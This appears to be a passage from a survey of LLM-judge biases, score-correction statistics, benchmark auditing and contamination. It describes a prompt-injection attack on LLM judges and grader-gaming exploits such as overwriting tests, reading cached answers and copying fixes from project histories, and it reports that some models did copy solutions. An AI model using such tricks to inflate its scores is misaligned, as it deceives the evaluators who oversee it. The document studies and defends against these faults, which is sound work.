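*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. Researchers measure it by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. It was the best-known fault of early LLM judges, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it had almost disappeared from five judges from 2026. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also tested five judges and measured a position effect of at most 0.04, compared with 0.10 to 0.76 for differences in style.

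Other recent tests still find strong order effects. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of text summaries from the SummEval collection, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for 142 pairs, with only a mild lean towards the second summary.

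In *Tampered ML* (2026), LLM judges compared the design of a machine-learning study with a copy that contained a planted flaw. They often picked the sound design when the two were shown in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, according to a second LLM judge. It could find the flaw, but whether it did depended partly on the order. Position bias varies with the judge and the task, so evaluators have to measure it on their own items.

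The way the harness reads the verdict can exaggerate the bias. To save money, some harnesses take the most probable verdict from the judge's first token instead of letting it write a response. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have begun its response with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but 47.5% of those the judge reached after writing its response.

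The usual remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this. For four judges, the verdicts that changed with the order had matched the reference on 47 to 51% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The stable verdicts matched on 60 to 69%, so agreement between the two orders doesn't show that a verdict is right. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that if too many moderate differences become ties, the benchmark can understate real improvements.

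*Length bias* can favour longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges*, three of the five judges preferred the longer version of an answer, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When one answer had been cut short, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they were not responding to length alone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length bias in all five of its 2026 LLM judges. Because judges differ, a correction for one can make another worse. Even so, five combinations of judge and countermeasure in *Judging the Judges* produced statistically significant gains of 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points.

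Adding more judges may not correct a bias that most of them share, because the biased judges will outvote the rest. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, some changes to the sentiment of a text flipped almost every judge's verdict, while other changes flipped almost none.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. On questions the judge itself got wrong, the test compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only the difference counts as self-preference, since any judge makes mistakes on hard questions.

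*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a judge ranked its own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and they favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer had almost no effect. The bias was about 8% smaller when the judges knew.

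Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result with a different kind of task. Their judges scored selections that models had made rather than text they had written, so there was no writing style to favour. The judges showed no self-preference when the selections were unlabelled. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

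The two studies are compatible if judges favour text that resembles their own. The medical study similarly describes the effect as an affinity for a model's own output. However, familiarity does not seem to explain all of it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that the judge found highly predictable. On a scale where 1 means no preference, self-preference was still 1.48 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. It is safest to use a judge from a different family than any of the tested models, but this is difficult when a benchmark compares all the leading developers.

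### The constant answer that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant text in reply to every question. One of their targets was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions and used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a reference model. Simple boasts, such as claiming that the answer met every criterion, won less than 1% of the time.

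The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It contained an instruction to disregard the real answers, then a fake task, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. The judge tended to pick the first of two equal answers, and Zheng and colleagues arranged the labels so that this counted as a win for their program. The win rate was 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Adding a string of odd characters and words, found by random search, raised it to 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues tuned the string on other questions, so the attack did not require access to the benchmarks' questions.

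Evaluators have since moved to newer judges, many of which show much less of the position bias that the trick exploited. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on 2026 judges, so it is unclear whether the attack would still work. But a judge still reads its own instructions and the answer as one text, and the answer can contain hidden instructions meant to sway it.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

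If evaluators know how often a judge errs, they can correct the average score without knowing which verdicts were wrong. They need the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of correct answers it accepts) and *specificity* (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge accepts 540 of the 600 correct answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so the observed score is 62%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

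true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 60%. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by the denominator, 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. This judge overstates the scores of models with a true rate below 67% and understates the scores of models above it.

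The bigger danger is a judge whose error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model is also right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.7. The judge accepts 540 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, for a score of 66%, so two equally good models seem to be 4 points apart. Correcting both scores with the first model's specificity widens the gap to almost 6 points, because the first score becomes 60% and the second becomes (0.66 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 65.7%. The second score is corrected to 60% only if the specificity is measured on the second model's own answers.

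Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 when it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, is from the same family as Gemma 3 12B but also ranked Qwen higher.

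On mathematics, the judges' error rates looked similar for both models, and the true gap was only 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and to make weaker claims when these are low or differ between models.

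Evaluators estimate these error rates by having people label a sample of answers, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the corrected score. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate the error rates of the judge in the first example. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the standard error of the corrected score is then about 3.4 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. If people instead labelled 200 random answers and reported the average, the standard error would be 3.5 points, so using the judge saves almost no labelling.

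Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the judges improved on using human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an earlier version of the benchmark Zheng and colleagues attacked, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to be worth using.

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, makes better use of the labels. It takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on a small labelled set. An improved version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information. In the example, this version makes 200 labels about as useful as 400. Fiedler found that it correctly put Gemma ahead in biology but overstated its lead as 13 to 15 points. It also needs new labels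 for every model tested.

### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can save when the tested model is at least as good as the judge. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the human label is the truth. The judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- People label a random sample of answers, and the judge can score as many more as the evaluator likes.
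- The correction uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The corrected score must be unbiased, meaning right on average, whatever the judge's error rates are for that model.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are.

The proof has two parts. First, the most that the judge can multiply the value of the human labels is

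1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Prediction-powered inference reaches this maximum as the number of judged answers grows, and no other unbiased method can exceed it. If *ρ*² is 0.5, each label is worth two. More verdicts from the same judge cannot raise the limit, because people still have to find out how biased it is.

Second, *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are false. Then *ρ*² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, the factor falls to 1.25. If it accepts everything, it still makes only 10 mistakes, but its verdicts contain no information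 and the factor is 1. Even in the best case, the factor approaches 2 only as both the model and the judge become nearly perfect.

The last case also shows why high agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. A judge that accepts every answer would agree with human graders on 90% of this model's answers. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

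A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge marks an answer correct only when it matches its own, and every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. Each extra correct answer then counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues found a milder effect with real models. When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, judged the ten leading models of July 2024, it changed their order considerably.

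In the paper's experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the tested model. It was higher only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof does not depend on their age.

The theorem leaves several ways out:

- **Judging is much easier than the task.** If the judge makes only a fraction *ε* as many errors as the tested model, the limit becomes 2/*ε*. With a model that fails on 10% of the questions and a judge that errs on 2%, a label could be worth up to ten.
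- **The tested model is weak.** A company choosing among small, cheap models can use a much stronger judge.
- **The judge is strong on some topics.** Evaluators can correct each topic separately, and the judge may beat the tested model on some of them. The gain was small in practice: when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects.
- **The evaluator assumes equal error rates.** Labels from one model's answers could then serve for every other model. Fiedler's biology example shows how badly this can fail.

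Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict improved the results slightly, but Dorner and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a similar limit of 2 in that case.

### Making the judge's task easier

A *reference answer* lets the judge compare two texts instead of solving the problem. This is the most direct way to make judging easier than the task, and people write one reference per item instead of labelling every model's answers. The judge still has to recognise equivalent answers, so the Key Problem remains in a milder form. On questions with many good answers, a single reference can also lead the judge to reject good answers that differ from it.

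A *rubric* lists what a good answer should contain, so the judge can check one point at a time. This makes its verdicts easier to inspect, but there is little evidence that it removes self-preference. The bias appeared in rubric-based grading on both HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that removing the rubric did not weaken the bias.

*Tools* let a judge check a claim instead of relying on its impression of the text. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of this approach, contrasts it with ordinary judges, which use only the material the evaluator supplies. A judge with a calculator could have added 45 and 8, and one with a command line can run a program before grading it. Tools help most with claims that have a definite check, but evaluators can often score those without a judge, using a numeric check or program tests. Tools help less with grading the quality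 of an essay, because there is nothing to run or look up.

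## Auditing a benchmark for faulty items and weak graders

A benchmark can fail good work and pass bad work, and the average score doesn't reveal either problem. Auditors should check for both before the first real evaluation, because a fault found later casts doubt on every score published until then.

### Checks to run before using a benchmark

Evaluators can begin by solving a random sample of items by hand. They should use only the description and tools the model will have, and submit their answers to the real grader. If a competent person's answer fails, comparing it with the reference answer usually shows whether the person or the item is wrong. Because the sample is random, evaluators can also use it to estimate the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark. If 5 of 100 sampled items are faulty, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%.

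Software can also submit the reference solution to every item, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues advise in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). An item that rejects its reference solution is broken. This check can miss unfair items, such as the scikit-learn test that requires the maintainers' exact wording. That test accepts their fix but fails most other valid repairs, which only someone who tries the item without seeing the answer will notice.

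The next step is to read the items that strong models fail and any they surprisingly pass. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for outliers in trial runs. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. They found such a shortcut in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. Agents passed one type of attack in every trial run. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted a forbidden server, so the agents could pass by contacting it themselves instead of making the website do so. Fixing this flaw lowered their success rates by 10%.

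Then evaluators should run a do-nothing agent, which submits an empty answer to every item. It costs almost nothing to run and should score zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, treat any item that such an agent passes as faulty. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the do-nothing agent passed 38%, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35%. When a ticket cannot be changed, a better grader could check that the database is unchanged and also require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it cannot be changed.

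Auditors should also try to score points without doing the task. They can guess, give every item the same response, list all the possible answers, or address instructions to an LLM judge. On τ-bench, an agent that prints the whole database passes 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader only searches the response for the expected text.

Auditors need to check whether the agent can reach reference answers, tests, scoring code or the file that holds the result during a run, and make sure that nothing remains from earlier tasks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests where an agent could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without completing a job. KernelBench left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where submitted code could read them.

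*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark built with these checks in mind, in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Trial runs exposed shortcuts, so the developers moved the test data to where the agents could not access it. A separate agent now computes the score with standard code, and another reads every transcript for signs of *grader gaming*, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. The developers compared the transcript reader's verdicts with human judgements before relying on it.

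### Faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 items (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the code that were not in the description. In one item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the task is to improve the handling of type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a repair that gives the function another name fails before any test has run. In another 26 items, the tests covered behaviour that was not part of the described task. For example, the maintainers of sympy had fixed three faults in one function at once, but the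 item's description covers only one of them, while its tests cover all three. The other seven items had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to items that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely. The 82 faulty items make up at least 16.4% of the 500-item benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the items. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests probably accept correct repairs, but some may also accept incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's items without a correct repair.

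A benchmark's scores come out too high if its tests pass incorrect solutions and too low if they reject correct ones. These faults are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI's audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but its main finding was that tests rejected correct solutions.

Items that reject correct work limit how high an honest model can score. A model that solves every sound item in SWE-bench Verified and fails the 82 faulty ones scores 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. If that model passed only sound items, it solved about 97% of them and could gain only 2.7 more points, which is less than the gap of about 4 points that a benchmark of this size can reliably detect.

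A model can score above this 83.6% ceiling because it can sometimes pass a faulty item. It may guess the name that the maintainers chose, infer it from the project's conventions, or recall the fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made OpenAI suspect contamination. A score above the ceiling does not prove that a model cheated, but it must include items that the model passed partly through luck or prior knowledge, so it is weaker evidence of programming skill than it appears.

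### Faulty items in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and are drawn from the histories of code projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

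This time, an automatic filter examined all 731 tasks and the models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In the first, agents inspected the code, ran the tests and studied why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This group judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers assessed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

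The two reviews agree, but they were not fully independent. The engineers formed their own opinion first, but they had access to the automatic analysis. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the other 445, and the true share of broken tasks could well be higher than 30%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups. Some tests were too strict about how the code should work. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Lastly, some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An agent studying failed attempts may easily miss this fault, because it shows up in attempts that passed.

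Only the first three groups limit how high a model can score honestly. The two reviews put between 23% and 25% of the benchmark in these groups, so the highest honest score would be 75 to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks that the reviewers thought would reject correct work. It may have passed some by correctly inferring a project's conventions, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some tasks. The model may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its model rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

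### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

Items written by experts can be just as faulty. FrontierMath consists of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem before Epoch AI launched the benchmark in 2024, but a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024).

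That estimate was much too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the share rose to 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and drops 12. The faults affected 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 19 of the 50 in the hardest.

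The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI added problems after the launch, but the new problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer who finds the author's solution convincing may miss a small mistake. Models were little help in checking answers in 2024, when the best ones solved less than 2% of the problems. Once models could solve most of them, a disagreement between a strong model's answer and the reference answer became a good reason to check the reference answer. An audit before release may therefore find only some of the errors in very difficult items, and evaluators should repeat it as models improve.

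Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the errors raised scores across the board but left the ranking of the models much the same. This is expected, because when a reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. The old scores were still useful for comparing models, but they understated how much research mathematics the models could do.

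### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist organises these faults around two conditions, both of which must hold for a score to measure the intended ability. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has that ability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

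A task lacks validity if an agent without the ability being tested can complete it through a shortcut, or if a fault in the setup stops a capable agent. For instance, a web-browsing task becomes impossible if the website blocks the agent after too many requests. Outcome validity fails if the grader accepts bad work or rejects good work.

The two conditions are hard to separate in practice. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent on τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but they list it under outcome validity checks in their detailed results. Both classifications make sense, because the designers could either replace the tasks that need no action or have the grader look for evidence that the agent understood the rules.

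The checklist has 43 checks, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. To develop it, Zhu and colleagues studied 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, along with published reports of faults. Besides the two kinds of validity, the checklist covers reporting: whether the developers publish their data and code, give measures of statistical uncertainty, compare results with simple baselines, and estimate the effect of faults they cannot remove.

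Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks of coding, cybersecurity, web browsing and other work with computers. Seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight were published without acknowledgement of their design weaknesses. A benchmark earned one point for each check it satisfied, whatever the check's importance. These totals can mislead, because one failed check can matter more than all the others, as it did in SWE-Lancer. The measured effect of each fault is more informative than the total.

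Those effects varied widely. The strict and lenient matching in WebArena inflated scores by at most 5.2%, while KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. In OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. The estimated 28-point loss from outdated websites is for one agent on these Chrome tasks, not for OSWorld as a whole.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. One of its graders was meant to detect an attack that makes a database pause, but it searched the database's log for the pause command without checking that the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5%. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs improved the benchmark. The checklist is useful to developers who apply it carefully, but someone has to work through it again for every new benchmark and revision.

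### BenchJack's automated audits

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to automate part of this work. It directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in their experiments) to look for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It can find a weakness before any model has exploited it, unlike a program that reads transcripts for signs of cheating.

The researchers first reviewed known cases of grader gaming and grouped their causes into eight classes, which they turned into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the design fault behind each class and one of the safeguards they recommend. A *container* is an isolated software environment in which an agent works.

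| Class of flaw | Design fault | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. | Run the grading code outside the agent's container. |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers, on disk or online. | Keep answers and grading criteria out of the agent's files. |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as part of its own program. | Treat answers as data and never execute them in the grader. |
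| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | The agent's answer enters the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the instructions. | Mark off the agent's text and compare the verdict with rule-based checks. |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any response that contains a short expected text. | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers. |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The scoring code checks something easier than the task, or skips a check. | Confirm that every check runs, and test an agent that does nothing. |
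| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a log or result file that the agent could have changed. | Copy the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it. |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require, such as administrator rights. | Grant only the access that each task needs. |

These classes overlap. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container. The harness restores the original test files but leaves other files the agent added, so the submitted code can influence the test report that determines the score. Wang and colleagues use this as their example of isolation failure but list it under trusting untrusted output in their overview of the results.

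An audit has three main stages. In the *reconnaissance* stage, BenchJack finds the code that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task files and any LLM judge. It lists all the tasks and maps the points where something from the agent reaches the grader.

In the *flaw scan*, BenchJack searches the benchmark for each of the eight classes of flaw and records every flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Conventional security software helps find flaws that have a recognisable form, such as code that executes an agent's answer, but the coding agent has to read the code to find flaws in the scoring logic, because they have no such pattern.

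In the last stage, *exploit construction*, BenchJack writes a program to get the highest possible score without solving any task, then runs and improves it. The program must start the evaluation in the official way and use only information and actions available to a tested model. Its score shows whether a suspected flaw is real, which is hard to establish otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used a program called BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, MLE-Bench, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, WebArena, NetArena and AgentBench. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, where it succeeded on only one group of tasks because the tasks vary so much.

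The number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. Isolation failures, for instance, were less common than gaps in the evaluation logic but much easier to exploit across a whole benchmark. Isolation failure and trusting untrusted output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores.

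A high score from BenchJack is strong evidence that a benchmark has a weakness, but a low score does little to show that it is safe, because an audit can miss a stronger exploit. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, in which the best exploit for OSWorld scored 73%. The later audit reached more than 90%.

### Repairing the flaws

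Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, using BenchJack's program and list of flaws for that benchmark. After one round, almost none of the original programs still worked. But when BenchJack audited the repaired benchmarks again, it found new ways to pass tasks without solving them, and the share of tasks it could pass this way had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks.

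Those four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Up to three rounds of auditing and repair brought the share below 10% on all of them, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round. When the agent and the grader run in the same environment, fixing one exploit leaves others, so the developers have to separate the two. Wang told Buntz that many benchmarks skip the design stage where conventional software projects would settle such questions.

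Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks for further rounds because these had responded well to the first, so the success on them does not apply to benchmarks in general. Claude Code also both attacked and repaired the benchmarks. A share of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but a different model or a skilled person might still find one. The section on benchmarks that test benchmarks covers how well such tools detect faults.

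Repairs can also introduce new errors. A grader that accepts only a narrow form of answer is harder to game but may reject correct answers more often. After each repair, evaluators should therefore rerun the grader on the reference solutions and on the correct answers that people wrote during the first audit.

### Were published scores inflated?

One can object that BenchJack's results show only what is possible, not that any published score was too high. Wang and colleagues gave BenchJack the full source code of each benchmark and told it to look for weaknesses. A model in an ordinary evaluation is told to do the task and usually can't read the grading code. Some evaluators also run a benchmark more securely than its developers do, as Epoch AI does with SWE-bench Verified.

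The objection is correct about the near-perfect scores. Even if a program can score 100% without doing any work, a model that scores 80% may still have done the work. The same caution applies to some of Zhu and colleagues' figures. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by replacing the tests, but this does not mean that any agent did. The do-nothing agent's 38% on τ-bench is the most that an agent could gain from those tasks.

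Other figures do describe real results. Zhu and colleagues based their estimate for KernelBench on programs that an AI system had written in an earlier study, and the faults in CVE-Bench raised the scores of actual agents. The grader gave these agents credit for wrong or incomplete work, so they did not need to look for a weakness. In a few known cases, models have also exploited a flaw. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that it copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers, worth about 20 points, from the projects' histories.

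Weak graders have inflated some published scores, but nobody knows by how much on most of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues compared how well BenchJack did before and after the repairs, but they didn't make the same comparison for ordinary models. Researchers could measure the inflation directly by running the same models on the original and repaired versions of a benchmark, with the same harness and several runs per item. They could then read the transcripts of the items whose results changed.

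The flaws are worth repairing whatever that test shows. Most of these benchmarks have public code, which future models may learn from, and stronger models may easily find weaknesses that today's models miss. If the developers don't fix them, evaluators will have to check every new model's transcripts before trusting its score.

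## Contamination and selective reporting by developers

A sound benchmark can still give a misleading score if a developer has prepared its model for that particular test, deliberately or not. Four practices can raise a score without raising the ability behind it. The training data may include the benchmark's items, which is *contamination*. They may instead include close imitations of the items. The developer may also run the same test throughout development and keep whatever changes raise the score, or test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. (Agents can also look up answers during a test, which the next section covers.)

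### Items in the training data

Most benchmarks are public and other websites copy their questions, so developers who collect training text from the web can pick them up by accident. But finding an item in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four values, only one of which made the program work, and nothing in the task indicated which. Singh trained one copy of each model on the answers to half of the tasks and a second copy on those to the other half, then compared the two copies on every task.

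Without training on the answers, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Training on the answers added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduced the gain, so evaluators cannot rely on rewording an old benchmark to remove the effect of contamination. The sizes of these gains do not carry over to real benchmarks, because a model can also work out the answers there and because the training data in this experiment repeated each answer record 32 times.

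The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a family of small language models, searched for five-word sequences from the benchmark questions and gave rare sequences more weight. It also compared embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, to find reworded items. These searches require the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. Word matching also misses paraphrases and translations, while a looser search flags harmless text on the same subject.

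Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence of contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) checked 513 MMLU questions using only public data and interfaces. It flagged 13.8% as contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points. The rate reached 66.7% in philosophy, but that is probably only six of nine questions, since the sample covered 57 subjects.

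Benchmark authors can make contamination easier to find by adding a *canary string*, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, to every file. Developers can then delete any document containing the string from their training data, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. If it can, the model has almost certainly trained on a text containing the string, but that text may have been an article about the benchmark rather than the items themselves. If it can't, the model may still have trained on copies of the items that lack the string.

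### Tests of memorised wording

Auditors without the training data can check for contamination by testing whether a model predicts a benchmark's wording unusually well. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and they tend to give the actual next word a higher probability in text from their training data. But they also predict simple text well, so auditors need something to compare the benchmark with.

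*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods of making this comparison on 25 models, most with known training data. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

*LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has not trained on. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia, a family of research models, but any other difference between the two sets can produce a false positive. For example, it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the OLMo 2 model had trained on parts of MMLU and the reading test DROP. It also missed every case of training on a set of medical exam questions.

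*Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* has a model write the comparison texts, so it doesn't need unseen items. When the model had only 2,000 examples to learn from, a simple classifier could easily tell its texts from real ones, and this difference hid any sign of memorisation. The method was right in 12 of the 32 Pythia cases, fewer than if it had always answered "no". It was right in 23 when the model learned from far more text, but few benchmarks are large enough for that.

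*CoDeC* measures whether a model predicts a benchmark item better when another item from the same benchmark is added to the prompt. The added item usually helps, but it helps less if the model was trained on the benchmark. CoDeC flagged all 32 Pythia cases, including the 16 in which the models had not trained on the items, because it could not distinguish those items from similar ones in the training data. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend it only for comparing many models on one benchmark and finding outliers.

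All three methods need the model's word probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. A negative result also applies only to the version of the model tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of detection methods, warns that none of them can certify that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated.

### A freshly written twin

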